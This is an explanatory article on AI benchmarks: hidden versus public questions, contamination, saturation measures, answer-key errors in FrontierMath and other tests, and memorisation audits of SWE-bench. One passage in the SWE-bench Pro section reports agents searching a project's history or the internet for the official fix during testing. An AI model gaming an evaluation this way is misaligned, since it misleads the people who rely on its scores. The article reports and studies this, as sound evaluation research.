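Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). The other four, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. A difference of two problems out of 68 would normally be too small to rank models. But Epoch AI reran GPT-6 Astra on these two problems, and it solved one in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, so its success was not luck.

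With larger budgets and other changes to the setup, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems, including the one from 1931. It disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that the largest member can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough. These extra solutions do not count towards the score. Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all the attempts, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

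A low score may partly reflect the work of writing proofs in Lean, since a model could find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before formalizing it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

Bloom's selection is also personal, and he has said that other mathematicians would choose differently. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead evaluates models on randomly sampled conjectures.

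### How a published solution spoils a problem

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 originally unsolved problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the proofs came from an internal model and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

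Once a proof is public, it can enter the training data of later models. The risk is especially high for Lean proofs, many of which OpenAI put on GitHub. A future model could reproduce one from memory, and the checker would accept it because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by late October had this advantage. The latest published cutoff among them was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to leave out problems solved before the model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

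This keeps the comparison clean but makes it less informative. If a new model's cutoff falls after all 17 solutions, 51 problems remain. Those are probably the harder ones, and every earlier model scores zero on them, because any problem it had solved would have been removed. The test can then show that the new model solves a problem its predecessors could not, but it can't rank the predecessors.

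Filtering by publication date also misses proofs that a developer has found but not released. OpenAI had its October proofs before anyone else did, and a company in that position could train a new model on them before publishing. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so.

A model's failure to solve a problem remains informative even after a solution is public. If a later model can't solve a problem that an earlier one solved, Epoch AI would take this as a sign that the later model is weaker at mathematics.

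For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI instead collected 50 unsolved problems. It retires each problem once anyone solves it, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery, and therefore reports no percentage scores. Most of the problems require a specific mathematical object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, models may search the web, which is reasonable when there is no solution to find.

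A checking program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. It also removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs might have failed to recognise correct solutions, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath*.

It can also be hard to tell how much credit a model deserves for a solution. In September 2026 Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved by closely directing an AI system. A count of solved problems does not measure what a model can do alone, so the fixed budget and single attempt in FrontierMath Erdős are useful.

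### Problems with unpublished solutions

First Proof takes a middle position by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not yet published. Each problem therefore has a solution of known length that experts can compare with a model's proof. In February 2026, the organisers posted the first batch of ten problems with encrypted answers (*First Proof*, 2026).

The first batch was an informal experiment open to anyone, and the organisers did not grade the results. From the second batch onwards, they ran the systems themselves and recruited about 30 mathematicians to referee the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Contributors to the second batch agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems except under zero data retention, and not to work for AI companies during the project. Across four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least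 one solution that was correct or needed only minor revisions.

In the third batch, in October 2026, five systems had 24 hours each. Incorrect proofs could receive negative scores, so a system was better off leaving a problem blank than submitting a bad proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the systems and their underlying models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for each.

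| System | Underlying models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (five left blank) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The top three systems could search the web for related mathematics, but the solutions were not online. This is an advantage over contest problems, whose answers can appear on the web within days.

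First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, and presents this as evidence of improvement. The comparison is weak because going from seven to nine correct out of ten is a rise of 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 17. The problems and scoring also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate. Differences between systems within a batch are easier to interpret because every system faced the same problems.

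First Proof differs from FrontierMath Erdős partly in difficulty. Each of First Proof's ten problems in October was solved by at least one system, so a future batch of similar difficulty may not separate the best systems. Adamczewski and Bloom had already suggested that First Proof's problems might be too easy for current AI. But models can answer First Proof in ordinary mathematical prose, so a low score does not reflect trouble with Lean.

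First Proof publishes the problems, the human solutions and the AI systems' proofs after each round, which lets anyone check the grading but makes the problems unsuitable for testing later models. The organisers plan another batch for January 2027. They will again need mathematicians willing to hold back finished results, and referees to read every proof.

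## The case that hiding questions gains little

Some researchers doubt that hiding questions achieves much, even if nobody leaks them. One argument is that hidden benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models just as soon as public ones do. Another is that outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, so wrong official answers can stay in a respected test for a long time.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

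*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines which features make a benchmark saturate. The researchers collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules and up-to-date leaderboards, mostly ones used in at least five reports, and added a few others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each, including age, number of questions, languages, answer format, and whether the questions and answers were public.

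Their first hypothesis was that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. They call it stagnated if the top scores are tied but well below that level, because better models may separate again later.

To measure saturation, they take the scores of the best five models, s₁ down to s₅, and estimate the standard error of a score s as

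SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

where n is the number of questions. This is the usual formula with √n in place of n. Akhtar and colleagues made the change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With plain n, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and would almost never count as saturated. The next steps are

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

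S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, measured in standard errors. The saturation index S equals 1 when the two are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points for this 1-point gap, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

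Using √n treats those 500 questions as if there were only about 22. With the ordinary formula, which uses n, the standard error would be 0.7 points, R would be 1.4, and the index would be 0.14, which counts as low. The table gives the published index for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues work through in detail, and the index the same scores produce with n instead of √n.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with ordinary formula |
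|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice themselves by switching to the ordinary formula. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The ordering is therefore fairly robust, but the number of benchmarks counted as "saturated" depends heavily on the choice of formula.

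The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, since the formula doesn't measure how close the scores are to a ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues regard that as stagnation but still count it as very high saturation in their totals.

### What they found about private test sets

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The share of saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, though the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula includes the number of questions.

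Public and private benchmarks had similar index values, with no statistically meaningful difference. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the index from all the properties together. Age and number of questions had the most consistent effects, while whether the test was public had no reliable effect. According to the conference abstract of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, hiding test data "shows no protective effect".

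That conclusion rests on very few private benchmarks. One version of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* counts 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, while the conference version counts 52 and 8. Neither version identifies the private ones. The annotators recorded whether each benchmark "and ground-truth labels" were publicly accessible, but some tests on the list are hard to classify that way. GLUE hides only its answers, and Humanity's Last Exam has both public and private questions.

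With four private benchmarks, even the best possible result for secrecy would have been inconclusive. If hiding questions made no difference, chance would still leave all four unsaturated, against 29 of the 56 public ones, about 6% of the time, which just misses the conventional 5% threshold. With eight private benchmarks, if two were saturated (25%, against 52% of the public ones), chance would produce a result at least that favourable to secrecy about 15% of the time. A study of this size would therefore probably miss the effect even if hiding questions halved the rate of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index values themselves, which carry more information than a yes-or-no count, but four or eight cases still can't rule out a large effect.

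The regression does not resolve this. It has 20 terms for 60 benchmarks, and the estimate for public availability appears only as a point and an interval on a chart, without a number.

Private benchmarks may also differ from public ones in ways that affect the index. Akhtar and colleagues found the two groups similar in age, but hidden sets are often small. ARC-AGI-2, for instance, has 120 tasks in each hidden set. If the best model on a 120-question test scores 55% and the fifth scores 45%, the index is 0.80, which counts as high. The same scores on a 1,000-question test give 0.53, which counts as moderate. Small size would therefore make hidden sets look more saturated. But people who hide questions often also make them unusually hard, which could keep the top models' scores apart for longer.

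The history of ARC-AGI more directly supports the claim that secrecy doesn't make a test last. Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation despite long exposure. ARC-AGI-1 has since saturated on its hidden tasks, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games rose from almost zero to almost 100% in six months. LiveBench's index shows that refreshing questions has not prevented convergence either. Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets, so they object to relying on secrecy alone.

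### Learning the kind of question

In their conference slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) suggest why private test sets might not help. They write that hiding questions has no protective effect once a test's "distributional characteristics" are known, meaning its subject, format, and the kind of reasoning it requires. A developer can learn these from a handful of published examples. The study didn't test this explanation, and its conference version acknowledges that the analysis does not identify the cause.

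Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide better evidence, having measured how much training on the test task can raise scores. They studied 56 language models that had not been tuned for chat by their developers, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because around then developers' technical reports began to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer material into the first stage of training.

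Newer models might do better simply because developers used more computing power to train them. To separate this from other causes, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. cₑ is the computing power at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same computing power.

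The newer models' advantage over the older ones was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The team then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

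The team also ran the reverse experiment using only older models, giving some copies the practice and leaving others alone. The practised copies beat the others by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the gaps between newer and older models in the first comparison.

Memorised test questions could also have helped the newer models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the questions' format. They used HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Testers normally score both by checking which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage under that scoring. But when the team listed the four answers under letters and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.

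Removing the lettered options from MMLU had the opposite effect, shrinking the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The questions and answers were the same in both formats, so memorising them is unlikely to explain the lead. The newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this, because a developer who knew only that MMLU used four-option questions could have gained much of the same seven points.

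It is less clear how far the result applies to current models. The models in the study are small by today's standards, and a leading model in 2026 has little left to learn about the four-option multiple-choice format. The closest modern equivalent is a developer generating huge numbers of puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI and training a model on them. This may teach the model more than a format, since it might also get better at other kinds of puzzles. Similarly, practice on arithmetic word problems makes a model better at solving them, which some users want. The score is misleading only to the extent that people read it as a measure of some broader ability.

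### Hardt's proposal

Moritz Hardt, who wrote that paper with two co-authors, is a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and has since published a book on benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific practice before comparing them. They think a fair comparison requires this because testers can't reliably detect, forbid or discourage training on the test task. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became a normal way for athletes to prepare.

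The method worked well in the paper's own experiments. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models, trained on a collection with little test-like material, did no better than guessing. After the practice, all three families scored about equally well for the computing power used to train them. The practice also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy for a given amount of computing power, to about a sixth of its former size.

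Testers can't easily apply the method to the models people most want to compare. They would have to train each model further, using either its parameters, which the leading companies keep secret, or a training service from its developer. An independent tester would therefore need the companies' cooperation, and would then be ranking specially trained versions that customers can't use.

The method also doesn't require publishing the test. ARC-AGI-2 already combines public practice tasks with hidden scoring, although it doesn't ensure that every developer practises equally. With ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation instead tried to give developers less to practise on. The method and ARC-AGI-3 both assume that knowing the kind of question helps, but they differ over whether it's more realistic to give that help to every developer or to none.

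### Saturation is a poor measure of inflated scores

The main reason to hide questions is to keep scores honest, but a benchmark can saturate even if every score is honest. If five companies all build models that can solve every problem in a test, the test can no longer distinguish between those models, even if the questions stayed hidden. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe saturation as a neutral event that may mean models have mastered the task.

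The index has little to do with contamination. Suppose the five best models on a 1,000-question test have true accuracies of 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 72%. The index would be 0.57.

Now suppose that all five have memorised the same 15% of the questions. By the earlier formula for memorised questions, p + c(1 − p), the top score rises to 83% and the fifth to 76.2%. Every score is now three or four points too high, but the index has only moved to 0.64, and the benchmark is still classed as moderately saturated.

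If only the top model has memorised those questions, it scores 83% while the fifth model stays at 72%. The gap widens and the index drops to 0.33. Contamination has made the benchmark look less saturated, so an owner who judged by the index would think the test had become more useful.

So even a much larger study that found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks would show that owners shouldn't expect a hidden test to last longer, but not that hiding questions is pointless. To find out whether hiding prevents inflated scores, researchers have to compare the same models on public questions and on unseen ones of equal difficulty, as they did with a new test set for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet.

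The argument that models can learn the kind of question on a test is stronger, because it doesn't depend on saturation. Secrecy can't stop scores from rising this way. But it may still prevent contamination, and a public test is exposed to both problems.

### Errors in FrontierMath

The other argument against hiding questions is that fewer people can find the test's mistakes. A question can have a wrong official answer or ambiguous wording. A developer who sees a strong model "fail" a question on a public test can look into it and report the mistake, but if the test is hidden, the owner has to find it.

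FrontierMath, a benchmark from 2024, has problems that range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level in Tiers 1 to 3 and reach research level in Tier 4. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after human review.

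The corrected version came out a month later, on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of changes in each part of the benchmark.

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. That is more than the one third it had flagged in May, possibly because the final count also includes less serious errors. The share of faulty problems was similar in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%). But the hardest problems, those in Tier 4, more often had errors that couldn't be fixed, and Epoch AI removed one in seven of them, compared with one in sixty of the others.

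Mathematicians had vetted these problems before release, so ordinary expert review had not been enough. Checking a problem is slow because, according to Epoch AI, a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Errors are also easy to miss because grading is automatic. Each model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer compares that answer with the official one. If the official answer is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, and nobody has to read the reasoning behind it.

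The corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts on the subject. Simple arithmetic explains why both can be true. Suppose a share e of the problems is so faulty that no model gets credit for them, and a model can solve a share p of the rest. Its score is

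p(1 − e)

If a third of the problems are faulty, a model that can solve 60% of the sound ones scores 40%, and a model that can solve 45% scores 30%. The better model still comes first, but both scores are far too low, the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 10, and no model can score above 67%.

The harm the errors did therefore depends on how people used the scores. Someone choosing between two models would usually have picked the same one despite the errors, but someone who wanted to know what share of such problems AI could solve, or how much room was left for improvement, would have been misled. Close comparisons would also have been less reliable, because a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

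Errors in the official answers leave model rankings unchanged only if they affect all models alike. A model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author gets credit for a wrong answer, and so does a model that has learned the official answers. Once the errors are corrected, the test's owner can use them to check for contamination. If a model gave the old, wrong answers far more often than other models of similar strength, the owner would have good reason to suspect that it had seen them.

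### Public benchmarks have errors too

Defenders of hidden tests can reply that publishing questions has not kept other benchmarks free of errors. A later re-examination of the 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam confirmed only 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 in doubt. The share that needed revision, 46%, is slightly higher than the share of faulty problems in FrontierMath. The eight models tested on both versions scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the changes. Some of the public software tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are also flawed.

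*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* lists documented quality issues for 40 of its 60 benchmarks, most of which are public. That figure covers contamination, bias and unstable test setups as well as wrong answers, so it isn't an error rate. Still, it suggests that many people keep using benchmarks with known faults.

The reply is good as far as error rates go. Outsiders can check a published question, but checking takes work, and few people are paid to verify other people's benchmarks. Difficult questions also contain more errors than easy ones, whether they are public or private, because fewer people can spot the mistakes.

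Publishing the questions makes more difference once somebody has found an error. Anyone with the expertise can compare the revised questions in Humanity's Last Exam with the originals and dispute a change. Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, ten from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4. For the other 326, readers have to take its word that the new answers are right, as they did for the old ones. Epoch AI announced an embarrassing result about its own benchmark, which is some reason to trust it. A less scrupulous owner could have corrected the answers quietly or left them alone.

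AI review may reduce this disadvantage. An owner can now have a strong model search for errors without showing the questions to any outside expert. But checking the official solutions requires giving them to the model, which ordinary testing does not. If the model runs on a commercial developer's servers, this exposes more of the test than a normal run does. The owner can avoid that by running an openly available model on its own machines.

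Some hidden tests are also easier to keep correct than others. ARC-AGI-2 requires at least two people to solve each task, which catches most errors in the answer key before the test begins, because two people are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong grid. A comparable check would be too expensive for research mathematics.

An owner could let outsiders estimate the error rate without revealing the whole test. If 42% of a test's problems are faulty, a random sample of ten will contain at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time, and about four on average. Publishing ten of FrontierMath's 350 problems, or showing them to independent experts under a confidentiality agreement, would have been enough to show that something was badly wrong with the test. The sample has to be random, because an owner who chooses which problems to show will naturally choose ones it has checked.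 A sample that small would not locate the remaining errors or measure a low error rate precisely. To confirm that no more than 2% of problems were faulty, the experts would have to examine about 150 problems, almost half the test, and find no errors.

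## How much public questions inflate scores

Hiding a benchmark's questions isn't worthwhile if publishing them barely raises scores, because hiding them makes the test harder for outsiders to check. In early 2026, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified came from the models or the test, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It concluded that the test was both faulty and contaminated, and stopped reporting scores on it.

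### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from one of 12 public Python projects on GitHub, where a user reported a problem and a developer changed the code to solve it. The model gets the report and the code from before the change, and has to write its own fix. The fix must then pass two groups of automated tests that the model never sees. One group fails on the old code and passes on a correct fix, while the other checks that everything else still works.

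OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests require a detail that the description leaves out. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests check three bug fixes, but the description mentions only one.

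A coding task can unintentionally reveal memorization if it requires an arbitrary name that its description omits. A model that passes has either guessed the name or seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called "edit_only". GPT-5.2's reasoning included the correct detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

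GPT-5.2 may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from a copy of the benchmark. A programmer who knew Django well might remember it too. But that knowledge would not help with a company's private code, and many readers take the score as a guide to that kind of work.

OpenAI then searched for memorised material directly. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and had it question three other models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of the task. It could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the other model's answer. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

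All three models reproduced parts of tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a Django task's ID and part of a sentence from its description. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the code that the fix had changed, including a comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It gave details of the description, the corrected rule for valid usernames, and the line numbers of the change.

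The Gemini example is the most convincing. GPT-5.2's hint contained half of the fix, which is that the function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The Astropy fix deleted the lines that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, so they were already in the public code and the model could have learned them without seeing the fix.

The audit shows that models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it doesn't say how much more likely, or how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. The 31 near-impossible tasks allow a rough guess. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved them all from memory and would otherwise have failed them all, they added 6.2 points to its score. That figure is too high if the model solved some of them by lucky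 guesses, and too low if memory also helped it on the ordinary tasks.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of its tasks. The difference between the two scores would be an estimate of the inflation in points, if the cleaner tasks are as hard as the rest.

### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

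In the same February announcement, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks built in much the same way, with official solutions that on average change 107 lines of code in four files. It divides them into three splits.

| Split | Tasks | Source of the code | Questions public? | Scores public? |
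|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | No | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | No | Yes |

The open-source projects have "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. The licences seem to have worked only in part. When OpenAI applied its probing method to SWE-bench Pro, it found some contamination, though the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

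Scores on the commercial split have been lower from the start. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public split and 17.8% on the commercial one, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. Newer models show similar or larger gaps. In the next table, the public scores come from the same page and the commercial scores from Scale's separate leaderboard for that split. All eight results come from runs with mini-swe-agent, which lets a model work on code by typing commands.

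| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

Each drop has a 95% margin of error of six or seven points, so the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance.

Scale's researchers explain the gap in two ways. Scale Labs presents it as evidence that unseen code gives a more realistic measure of ability. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of commercial code. If they are right, the gap would exist even if no model had seen the public projects.

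The choice of projects could matter as much as either. Scale found that every model solved less than 10% of the tasks in some projects, while certain models solved more than half in others. If a model's success rate varied across projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between its average rates on 11 and 18 projects picked at random from the same pool would have a standard error of nearly six points. A ten-point drop could therefore come from chance differences in which startups sold their code.

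Models can also find a public answer during the test. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched a project's stored history for the official fix or downloaded the corrected code from the internet. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own runs, but it warns that stronger models may find other ways to get the answer. Private code has no corrected copy on GitHub, so this kind of cheating could widen the gap between public and private scores even without contamination.

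None of this easily explains why the models lost such different amounts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took the same two sets of tasks, and GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more. If the commercial tasks were simply harder, both scores should have fallen. GPT-5.4 may have gained more from exposure to the public projects, but the 11-point difference is the largest in the table and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

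Comparing scores from different test setups gives a misleading estimate of how much public questions inflate scores. GPT-5 scores 41.8% on Scale's current public leaderboard, in a run at high reasoning effort. At launch, it scored 23.1% on the public split and 14.9% on the commercial split. Comparing the current 41.8% with the 14.9% would suggest a drop of 27 points, but the drop between the two splits at launch was about 8 points. CAIS found that changing the agent software alone moved GPT-5's score by 25 points and GPT-5.4's by 4.

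OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on the public split of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Exposure to the public questions may explain some of this rise, but better models and better agent software would also raise scores.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as faulty (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). In one task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. In September 2026,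 Scale released a checked version of the public split with 642 tasks.

A score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with that many broken tasks. If nobody could pass a broken task honestly, the highest honest score would be about 70%. But the engineers found that in 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Excluding those tasks leaves about 25% with other faults, which raises the highest honest score to about 75%. By the engineers' count, the best model still passed at least 37 tasks whose faults tend to make correct solutions fail. It could have guessed what the tests required, looked up the fix or remembered it, but OpenAI doesn't say which.

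Scale already has better data on this question. Deng and colleagues held out a split similar to the public one to check for overfitting. If the two splits are equally hard, a gap of about five points would be statistically significant for a model that solves half the tasks. Even if they aren't, Scale could check whether the gap is larger for models released after September 2025, when it published the public split. But Scale Labs says it will not publish held-out results on its public leaderboards.

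### Newly written copies of older tests

Two older experiments took more care to match the difficulty of private and public questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI built as a private counterpart to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model, working from GSM8K examples and aiming for a set number of solution steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. From 2,108 initial problems they kept 1,205, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

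Several checks compared the new test set, GSM1k, with the public GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both.

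The largest drop in score from GSM8K to the new problems was 8 points. (Al-Lawati and colleagues give it as 13%, a figure from the first version of the study.) Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of such a gap is about two points for a model with 70% accuracy, and nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new set. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, as would be expected if they had memorised the questions.

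The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models may have filtered the training data better, or that the models may have been strong enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that one.

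Their interpretation fits with how memorisation affects scores, since models gain least from memorising questions when they could already answer most of them. Memorising 30% of a test adds only 1.5 points to the score of a model whose true accuracy is 95%, but 15 points if its true accuracy is 50%. A model that shows no gap on an easy test might therefore still gain substantially on a hard one.

Even the weaker models were not just reciting. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

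*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), the study that inspired GSM1k, found larger score drops with a different cause. ImageNet is a set of photographs that models classify by subject, and researchers had tuned models against the same test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original process. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and had online workers label them under the original instructions.

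Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a second, smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet a simple line described the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

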